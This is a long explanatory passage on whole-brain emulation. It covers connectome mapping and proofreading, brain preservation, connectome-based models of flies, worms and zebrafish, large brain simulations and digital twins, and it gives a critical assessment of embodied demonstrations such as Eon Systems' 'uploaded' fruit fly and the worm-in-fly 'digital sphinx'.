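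Januszewski and Rieger improved PATHFINDER further by training it partly on artificial neurons. They made these with a generative model trained on the shapes of 1,795 real mouse axons, and human experts could not tell them from real fragments. PATHFINDER then made 4.4% fewer errors, which Januszewski and Rieger say would save 157 person-years of work on a complete mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the total would be about 3,600 person-years, close to the 7.4 million hours calculated earlier from the system's speed. Mapping a mouse brain would therefore still take a few thousand people about a year, even with the best software available.

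Every correction also provides training data for the next program. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps and trained a single model on them. They still call proofreading the slowest step.

Protein barcodes avoid part of the problem by labelling each neuron from the inside. In PRISM, a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio, viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain of a living mouse. Each infected neuron makes its own combination of markers, which fill the cell out to its distant branches. After the animal's death, technicians expand the tissue, stain it for a few markers at a time and read the combination in each neuron fragment. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. Payne, Sheridan and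 colleagues made the method public in October 2025 in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*.

The accompanying paper, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, reports an eightfold gain in tracing accuracy and reconnections across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The tissue was about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, a fifty-thousandth of the mouse's brain. The gain applies only to neurons that had taken up the genes. Before this pilot, E11 Bio (2024) predicted that PRISM would make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper, but the pilot is too small to confirm that.

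Barcodes can be useful without being unique. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give 2^25 combinations, or about 34 million. In a human brain, around 2,500 neurons would share each combination, but they would be scattered, so researchers could usually tell them apart by position. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons would share both a barcode and a synaptic connection, a small fraction of the brain's 86 billion.

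Delivering the marker genes to the brain is a much bigger difficulty. A virus injected into the bloodstream currently reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells. Because only living neurons can make the markers, a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before death. Without it, a project to copy an adult would have to trace neurons by shape.

### Preserving a whole brain

The human cortex sample came from a living patient, so it is weak evidence of how a dead person's brain would look under the microscope. When blood stops flowing, cells begin to run out of oxygen within minutes. They swell, and small vessels become blocked. In animal experiments, researchers avoid this by pumping fixative through the blood vessels as they kill the animal, so that the fixative reaches the whole brain quickly.

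The best-known method for preserving large brains is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described in 2015. They pumped in glutaraldehyde, which locks proteins in place, then an antifreeze, and cooled the brain until it became a glass-like solid without forming ice. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, both preserved this way, after judges examined electron microscope images of samples from each. The images are good evidence that fine structure can survive throughout a large mammal's brain, though nobody has traced the wiring of a whole one to confirm it.

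In the animal experiments, researchers infused the chemicals under anaesthesia, before circulation had failed. A person's brain could get comparable treatment only if the procedure began at a planned time of death, which in practice means something like medically assisted dying, and only where the law allowed it. After an unexpected death, or a long decline in which blood flow to parts of the brain had failed, fixation would probably be patchy. A few badly preserved areas could cause errors in the map well beyond those areas, because every long axon that crossed them would be hard to follow.

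The brain's size also causes problems after fixation. Technicians can reliably process tissue in slabs about a millimetre thick, and a human brain is about 167 millimetres long. They would have to make well over a hundred clean cuts through the whole organ, then match millions of severed fibres across each cut. The work could wait for better microscopes, because a properly preserved brain keeps for decades.

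### What the wiring leaves out

Software can often guess from electron microscope images which transmitter a neuron releases, and the male fly map includes such guesses. But a transmitter's effect depends on the receptors on the receiving neuron. For example, Berg and colleagues treat fly neurons that release glutamate as inhibitory, while in a mammal's cortex glutamate usually excites. The receptors also affect the strength of the synapse, and the images show almost nothing of them. Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring the same neurons twice, electrically while they are alive and chemically afterwards, to find the smallest set of proteins that predicts how a synapse behaves. Current methods can distinguish about 20 proteins in expanded tissue.

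Neuromodulators can act on any nearby cell that has the right receptor, so a wiring diagram may show no link between the cells that release them and the cells they affect. Gap junctions, which connect cells electrically, are only about 2 nanometres wide and easy to miss. Dense maps include the non-neuronal cells called glia, but the cells' outlines don't show how they affect the neurons around them.

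Preserved tissue also doesn't record the brain's electrical activity at the moment of death, so the person's last thoughts would be lost. Modellers would have to choose a starting pattern of voltages and spikes and hope that the network settled into normal activity.

A map records only one moment, so it can't show whether a given synapse was getting stronger or about to disappear, or which rule was changing it. In well-studied circuits, other evidence can supply some of this missing information. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and combined the map with other data to model how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Unlike most of the human cortex, the fish's circuit has a known function.

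For an adult copy, a brain map from a single moment might be enough to capture what the person had learned, provided that the learning rules came from somewhere else. A raised emulation is harder because scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could map the same child at birth and again at age five. To learn how a brain grows, the modellers would have to compare children who had died at different ages and work out which differences came from growth and which were differences between individual children.

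## Brain models run on computers without a body

Researchers turn a wiring diagram into a brain model by writing an equation for each neuron and running all the equations together. They have done this for a fruit fly's whole brain and for its visual system, and have compared the results with activity in living flies. Others have made similar comparisons in worms. These comparisons are the best evidence so far on whether structure predicts activity, which matters because anyone copying a dead person's brain would have little besides its structure to work from.

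### From wiring to equations

Many of these models use point neurons, which follow this equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is the value V settles at without input, I is the incoming current, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the program resets V.

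For example, typical values for a fly neuron are a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input with R I equal to 10 millivolts at first raises V by half a millivolt per millisecond. The rise slows as V approaches −42 millivolts, and V crosses the threshold after about 24 milliseconds. If the neuron then cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds, it fires about 38 times a second. If R I is only 6 millivolts, V levels off at −46 millivolts and the neuron never fires. An error of a few millivolts can therefore determine whether a model neuron fires.

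A connectome shows which neurons contribute to I in this equation and through how many synapses, but it doesn't give the resting voltage, the threshold, the time constant or the effect of a single synapse.

### The fly brain and its 91%

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, ran a version of this equation for 127,400 neurons in FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same electrical values, taken from earlier work on flies. The only value they had to choose was the voltage contributed by a single synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts, which made a strong sugar signal drive a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Because this contribution fades within milliseconds, a spike at one synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. About 160 synapses would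 have to deliver spikes at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The feeding neuron MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then tested predictions on living flies, using genetic changes that let light switch chosen neurons on or off. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons unexpectedly suppressed feeding. They did the same in real flies. In both cases, the neurons could stop a fly from responding to weak sugar but not to strong sugar.

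Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiment. The predictions were about feeding and grooming, such as whether switching on a certain type of neuron makes the fly extend its proboscis. The strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's neurons, less than half a percent, so the tests provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the rest.

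Most of the 164 predictions came from a single screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But only 14 of the cell types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model's accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%.

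Shiu and colleagues also changed the strength of every synapse in the model, or of the inhibitory ones alone, to see whether its predictions changed. After a 30% increase in overall strength, 95% of the predictions matched those of the original model. This second 95% figure shows that the predictions don't depend on one finely tuned number, but it compares the model with itself, not with a fly.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that probably acts through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory neurons, and they expect the model to do badly in circuits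 where such chemicals matter a great deal. The model also omits hunger and other internal states, and its connection weights never change.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, an analysis of the fly's wiring, suggests why such a simple model can do well on reflexes. It describes the brain's activity as produced by small, largely independent groups of neurons, so that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If so, a modeller can get feeding right and most of the brain wrong. Only experiments that stimulate neurons can show how far signals spread.

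### Fitting the missing numbers to a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found the missing numbers by training their model. They combined maps of small parts of the fly's visual system into a repeating pattern, which gave them 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same electrical properties and that synapses between the same two types are equally strong, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million.

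To set these numbers, they showed the network video clips and adjusted it with the methods used to train AI systems until it could estimate how things in the clips were moving, using no recordings of neural activity. They then compared the network's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the typical prediction across the ten best networks was right for all 32. The networks also identified the neurons that detect motion.

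Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the networks still got brightness right but did badly on the direction of motion. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged the cell types into three broad classes, the trained networks did no better than the random ones.

The same wiring and the same training could also produce different brains. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks and looked at a neuron called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. In one group of networks it did the same, in a second group it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The group with the wrong direction was less than half a percent worse than the group with the right one, so task performance barely distinguishes them, though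 a single measurement of T4c in a real fly is enough to tell the groups apart.

A model of a human brain could have the correct connectome and perform well but still work differently inside, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. Training also requires a task, and nobody can specify the task of most regions of human cortex as precisely as motion detection in a fly's eye. Modellers could train a model of the whole brain to behave like a person, but many different settings might produce that behaviour, and the differences between them might show only in situations that the training left out.

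Better data on synapses would help. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, then tried to recover each neuron's activity from the wiring alone. The correlation between the recovered and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also had rough estimates of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in both cases. These results are encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected, although the artificial networks lacked the chemistry of living tissue.

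### Signals that the worm's wiring doesn't explain

The roundworm should be the easiest test, because its connectome has been available since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues switched on neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably to the first.

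They compared these responses with those predicted by a model that used the worm's wiring to follow signals along every route through the network. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But overall, the model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² was below 0). Many pairs of neurons joined by direct synapses showed no reliable response, and some neurons responded strongly to others they were barely wired to.

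Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of the synapses could have caused the mismatch. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements while keeping the wiring fixed. The match improved but was still poor, which suggests that something outside the wiring carries signals.

To find out, the team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and certain other chemicals that drift through the tissue. The wiring predicted the responses somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, and so probably communicate entirely through these chemicals. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, about as fast as other signals, so modellers can't treat neuropeptides merely as a slow background influence.

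The worms were immobilized and carried added genes that made them sluggish. A better model of the synapses might narrow the gap. Drifting chemicals may also matter less in a large brain, where they have further to travel, though human brains use neuropeptides too. Some modellers now test their work directly against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates simulated neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues did with real ones, and compares the two sets of responses.

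### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

Researchers can record nearly every neuron in a zebrafish larva at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned one such recording into a public test of brain models. For two hours, a six-day-old fish with its head held still watched moving patterns and tried to swim, while a microscope recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons about once a second. A model receives either the last four minutes of activity or only the last four seconds or so, and must predict the next half minute for every neuron.

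Lueckmann and colleagues compared several forecasting programs with two crude methods, one that repeats each neuron's recent average and one that repeats its usual response to the pattern being shown. The programs mostly did better than both, especially over the first few seconds. But when they were given only four seconds of activity and had to predict half a minute ahead, just 53 of 120 runs did better than repeating the usual response.

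When given four minutes of brain activity, a program that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as programs that could combine information from many neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that current programs don't make good use of the links between neurons. Errors were larger in the pallium, which probably takes part in learning and memory. Nobody knows how low the errors could go, because some of the brain's activity is random.

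None of these programs used the fish's wiring, so the results don't show whether knowing it helps. The team has also scanned the same fish with an electron microscope, and once the wiring map is ready, modellers can add it to their programs and see whether their forecasts improve. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes programs that AI wrote for the same test. In place of the missing map, one hybrid program adjusts each neuron's simulated properties according to its recent activity and learns a correction for the whole brain.

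A recording made once a second can't capture single spikes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model produces its activity the way the fish does.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Much larger simulations exist, but they contain far less information about any actual brain. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, and in 2009 he said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat, with some 37 million synapses. They had measured the shapes and electrical responses of sample neurons in slices of tissue, placed copies of these in a virtual block of cortex, and used rules to decide where the branches formed synapses. The neurons were very detailed, but the wiring was not that of any particular rat.

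The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found, began in 2013 with European Union funding and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its management and narrow focus. The project changed its leadership and put more effort into brain atlases, shared data and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain in the way Markram had described. Its researchers built simpler models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start.

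### Simulations of a mouse cortex and a human brain

In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons, each modeled as several compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The team used the Allen Institute's measurements of cell types and the pathways between regions. They had no complete map of the connections between neurons, so the program generated individual connections from statistics.

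The simulation mentioned earlier, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips, had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in Shanghai built it and calls it a Digital Twin Brain. They based it on MRI scans of a living person, which show the brain's shape, the rough course of its large fibre bundles, and changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The model used point neurons and had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, roughly a quarter of the number in a real brain.

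The Fudan team reported that the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals correlated closely with the person's own, but they had adjusted the model to fit those signals. One measurement in such a scan typically covers a cube of cortex 2 millimetres wide, which contains about 120,000 neurons at the density of the human sample described earlier. Very different firing patterns among those neurons could produce the same reading, so the match is weak evidence that any single simulated neuron behaves correctly.

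Researchers at Jülich in Germany reported in late 2025 that their software could scale up to a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. The network would have about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The work shows that the machine has enough computing capacity for such a network, not that researchers know enough about the brain to copy one.

| Simulation | Neurons | Measured in real brains | Filled in |
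|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | synaptic strength; identical electrical properties for all neurons |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain) | about 31,000 | shapes and responses of sample neurons | individual connections, by rule |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | about 9 million | cell types, pathways between regions | individual connections, from statistics |
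| Human brain (Fudan) | 86 billion | one person's MRI scans | every individual neuron and synapse |
| Human cortex (JUPITER, planned) | about 20 billion | approximate totals | every individual neuron and synapse |

The number of neurons is a poor measure of progress because a programmer can add neurons without learning anything about a brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has. Simulating one second of its activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors. Yet 18 years later, Randi and colleagues found that a model based on the wiring could not predict how signals travel among the 188 neurons in a worm's head. Better measures are how many of a model's connections and settings come from measurements, and how well it predicts experiments that weren't used to build it. By this standard, the fly model is well ahead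 of the human ones.

### Digital twins of individual people

A "digital twin" is a computer model of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that engineers update with measurements of that object. Neuroscientists now use the term for several kinds of brain model. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a twin of the part of a mouse's brain that processes images. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an AI model on large recordings of neural activity until it could predict how the mouse's neurons respond to pictures, which makes it a simulation rather than an emulation.

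Most digital twins of human brains are built for medical use. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (2026) describes models that combine scans of a patient's brain structure with recordings of its activity, so that doctors can account for differences between patients. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026), a preprint on mental illness, uses twins that simulate neurons and synapses. These twins are based on each person's anatomy and brain activity during a task, and are meant to show how a change at the synapses would affect a whole brain network. A model can be useful for this without containing any of the patient's memories.

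In September 2026 Ruohan Zhang, an AI researcher at the University of Warwick, and colleagues published a review, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*. The university's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026) presents it as an answer to how close researchers are to building a digital twin of a living human brain. As the review's title suggests, progress is limited by what researchers can measure in a living person, not only by computing power. Zhang told the university that the long-term potential of digital twins "is not to build larger computational models", but to build models with a meaningful connection to individuals.

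A more ambitious initiative at Stanford aims to build a digital twin of the human brain with money from private donors, according to a report by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, listed by the university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. The plan is to train the model on a large collection of MRI scans and recordings from magnetoencephalography, which picks up the faint magnetic fields of many neurons firing together.

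There are good reasons to doubt that training on such data could produce an emulation. Magnetoencephalography is much faster than MRI, but neither can pick out single neurons, let alone synapses. In the fly's visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues knew every connection in their model and still got networks that did the same task with neurons tuned in opposite directions. A human twin trained on scans would start with far less information about the wiring. It might predict a person's brain activity well in situations like those in the scanner, but it would have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary.

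### Testing whether a model is faithful

Zanichelli and colleagues want models tested not only on how well they predict activity, but also on behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, such as silencing the same neuron in the animal and in the model. Shiu and colleagues could make that comparison in flies, but it would be impossible for nearly all neurons in a human donor.

Tests of a human emulation would therefore rely heavily on behaviour. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies foundation define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. They propose a large set of tests at several levels. Some would compare spike patterns, including how often neurons fire, how regularly they fire and which ones fire together. Others are standard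 psychological tests of memory, planning, language, coordination and social understanding. For an adult copy, testers would also ask about private memories and set tasks from the person's profession.

The emulation should match the donor's performance, even where that performance is poor. If the donor had dyslexia, an emulation that read fluently would have failed. Linssen and Koene also point out that emulation itself might change a person's needs, goals and personality. They suggest testing the copy soon after it starts running, before new experiences could explain any differences.

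Some errors come from the computer rather than the brain data. For example, if the time steps are too long, simulated neurons can begin to fire together when real ones would not. Engineers can check for such errors by running the same model with shorter steps or more precise numbers to see whether its behaviour changes. Rerunning the model can't show whether they left out an important chemical, because it would be missing from every run.

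Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". It is also unclear what score would be good enough. People give different answers on different days, so the testers would need to examine the donor several times before death to learn how much the donor's answers normally vary. A copy that differed from the donor no more than the donor varied from week to week would be a very good match on those tests, but it could still differ in situations that no one had thought to test.

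## Brain models connected to simulated and robotic bodies

A brain model without a body responds only to the stimuli an experimenter chooses. Once it controls a body, its own movements determine what it senses next, and a small error can grow into a stumble within a second. Researchers have connected models of worm and fly nervous systems to bodies, mostly simulated ones. In many of these projects, separate software controls much of the body's movement, so the main dispute is over how much the brain model contributes.

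### How the loop works

Suppose a simulated fly puts its left foreleg in sugar. Software converts the contact into activity in the model's taste neurons for that leg, for example by making them spike 100 times a second. The brain model then runs for a few milliseconds while the spikes spread through its wiring. The software reads the activity of certain output neurons and converts it into movement, either as a force at each joint or as a general command such as "turn left". A physics program works out how the body moves, given its weight and contact with the ground. The leg's new position changes the signal to the taste neurons, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop.

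The equations given earlier for a brain treated the sensory input I as something that simply arrives. In a closed loop, it depends on the brain's previous output O:

B(t+1) = p(B(t), d(O(t))), I(t+1) = e(B(t+1))

B is the state of the body and its surroundings, and p is the physics. The decoder d turns neural output into movement, and the encoder e turns sensor readings into neural activity. A perfect brain scan would not contain p, d or e, so the modellers have to supply them. If they train the decoder until the body moves well, it may learn to produce good movement from almost any neural activity.

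### From a Lego robot to BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project founded in 2011, aims to simulate the whole roundworm *C. elegans*, including its body. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of its founders, used a program based on the worm's connectome to control a wheeled Lego robot. A sonar sensor replaced the neurons in the worm's nose, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and two motors replaced the motor neurons on the left and right of its body. IFLScience reported that the program activated the nose neurons whenever the robot came within 20 centimetres of an object, and the robot stopped. Stimulating its food sensor made it move forward.

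Busbice used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection, without fitting these strengths to recordings from worms. He said the robot responded to its surroundings as a living worm does, but the evidence for this was weak. A worm moves by contracting about 95 muscles in sequence, which bends its body in waves, and a robot with two driven wheels can't move in a comparable way. Stopping at a wall is also little evidence that the robot responds like a worm, because a few lines of ordinary code would make a robot do the same.

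OpenWorm's later software pairs a network model called c302 with Sibernetic, a model of the worm's body moving through fluid or gel, as the project's 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, explains. Other engineers have used a model of the worm's nervous system to control a physical robot with legs, which *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot* (2024) describes. Because worms have no legs, the robot's designers had to invent the link between motor neurons and limbs.

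BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in Beijing published in December 2024, connects a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated worm body. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a soft body with 96 muscles, made of 3,341 small tetrahedral blocks and placed in a simulated fluid. Each neuron has several compartments, and the neurons connect through both chemical synapses and gap junctions. The concentration of food around the body stimulates the sensory neurons, the network's output contracts the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration that the worm senses.

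Ma's team first collected measurements of the neurons' shapes, ion channels and electrical responses, used these to build a model of each neuron, and joined the models according to the connectome. At that point, according to the paper's text in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the network's structure was accurate but its activity was not yet realistic. The team then repeatedly adjusted values such as connection weights and synaptic delays until the activity matched what biologists had observed in worms.

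The team fitted the model to those observations, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence that it works like a worm. Its behaviour is a better test. The model moves like the worm, and its movement changed when the team altered its synaptic connections. Biologists could make some of the same alterations in living worms and see whether their movement changes in the same way.

The model is also less complete than some descriptions suggest. The National Biomedical Imaging Center describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system, but according to the paper, it includes 136 neurons, chosen because earlier studies had linked them to sensing and locomotion. That is 45% of the worm's neurons, half the share that even a minimal brain emulation requires. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) presents a worm model with muscles, a body and the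 complete somatic nervous system, which is the whole nervous system except the separate network in the throat. The 2025 paper criticizes other recent models for compromises that make them easier to train, such as using only part of the connectome or leaving out proprioception, the sense of the body's position.

### The fly that Eon Systems called an upload

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, then announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly.

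Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (technical post, 10 March 2026) explains that the company combined existing models. The brain is the whole-brain model by Shiu and colleagues, with input from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Other researchers built the body, NeuroMechFly, from an X-ray scan of a real fly and gave it 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model and commands back to the body. Eon's engineers acknowledge that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

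The commands come from a few of the fly's descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and from a motor neuron for the proboscis.

| Behaviour | Neurons stimulated | Output neurons read | What moves the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning towards food | taste neurons | oDN1 for speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for steering | walking controller trained to imitate flies |
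| Cleaning the antennae | touch neurons in the antennae | antennal descending neurons | grooming controller |
| Eating | sugar neurons on the legs and proboscis | MN9 | proboscis controller |
| Escaping from an approaching object | visual neurons | escape neurons | nothing yet |

The connectome therefore influences which behaviour the fly performs and when, but it doesn't coordinate the six legs or position the joints. In a real fly, the nerve cord does that, but Shiu's model doesn't include it. Eon's engineers compare their method to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. The fly's descending neurons correspond to those controls, but there are more than 1,000 of them, often working in groups, and Eon's software reads only a handful.

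Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a touch of sugar should drive the taste neurons and how far a given rate of firing in DNa02 should turn the fly, and they call these choices somewhat arbitrary. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead reports that the company used reinforcement learning to connect the parts. It may be referring to the walking controllers, which would partly reconcile the two accounts, but Eon's post says those were trained by imitation learning. The post also describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the simulation.

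Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), and said his company took seriously the possibility that it has experiences. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, objected publicly. He wrote that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and asked where that evidence was published. In a longer statement, he accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who would one day really upload a fly.

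Others objected to the design of the demonstration. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argued that a body that can already walk hides the failures of the brain model controlling it. If the model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the walking controller still turns it into a proper step. The setting is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment: clean itself when dusty, follow the taste of food, or eat on arrival. A short script with those three rules could produce much the same video. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who helped to build the fly visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

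Andregg replied that his team couldn't trace the fly's motor neurons because nobody had scanned its body, so they had connected the brain to the body using what biologists already know about the brain's commands. They plan to scan a brain and body together. He also argued that uploading is a matter of degree. On that view, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, when it had no body. Philip Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, conceded to The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy. He said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

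The critics are right that the walking would look lifelike whatever network sent the commands. Their case is weaker for the choice to eat, because the shuffling test by Shiu and colleagues showed that the link between sugar and feeding depends on the fly's wiring. But they ran that test before Eon added the body, and the post reports no comparison with a shuffled or random network in the complete loop. Without one, the video adds little evidence about the brain model. It does show that the parts can run together, which is useful engineering.

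Eon's technical post is much more cautious than Andregg's announcement. It describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, and warns against treating it as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, similarly describes such simulations in general as twins of the brain's wiring, run in a single assumed state, rather than of a living brain that changes.

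Carboncopies proposes stricter tests for an upload. The model should reproduce the ring of activity that a fly's brain uses as a compass, change its responses with the animal's internal state, and carry the memories or synaptic weights of one individual. Eon's fly fails at least the last two tests, because it doesn't learn, its internal state is largely missing, and its visual system comes from a repeating template rather than one fly's eyes.

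### Flies playing computer games

A second wave of demonstrations followed the publication of the male fly's connectome in September 2026. Within days, people posted videos of fly brain models playing the shooting game Doom and Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Others connected the models to Minecraft, to a robot and to a program that traded cryptocurrency.

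In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these videos. Most of the projects whose code he found lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had trained too heavily on one piece of music and couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly learned a fixed sequence of movements. In other projects, programmers added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or used AI training methods to adjust the connectome model itself. Mineault liked the public interest in the map, but wrote that the connectome was irrelevant in these cases.

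He regards a working sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem. The male fly's map includes the nerve cord, so it supplies the link between descending neurons and motor neurons that Eon's design lacks. A modeller would still have to convert each motor neuron's firing into a force in a particular muscle, and each joint's movement into activity in the right sensory neurons.

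### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Bingni Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. Their work showed that a convincing walk proves little. They started before Eon's video appeared and posted their results soon after it.

The worm part of the sphinx models all 302 of the worm's neurons, with connection strengths based on the number of synapses. The fly body produces 148 sensor readings of the positions and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues mixed these readings at random and sent the mixture to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. Signals from the worm's motor neurons then went to an artificial neural network, the decoder, which controlled 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

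They trained only the decoder, leaving the worm's synapses and the random wiring from the sensors unchanged. Using reinforcement learning, they rewarded the decoder when the fly's joints moved like those of real walking flies, which members of the team had recorded for earlier studies. After training, the fly walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and coordinated legs. Worms have no legs, so the walk can't have come from knowledge in the worm's connectome of how to use them.

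The method resembles reservoir computing, which OpenWorm's *DD026 Reservoir Computing Validation* describes as having three parts. An untrained input layer sends signals into a fixed network with many loops, the "reservoir", and a trained readout converts the network's activity into an answer. The loops mix each new signal with traces of earlier ones. In the sphinx, the moving legs send a repeating pattern into the worm network, so its activity rises and falls with each step. That activity contains scrambled information about where the legs are and where they have just been. The decoder can learn to unscramble it and produce the next movement.

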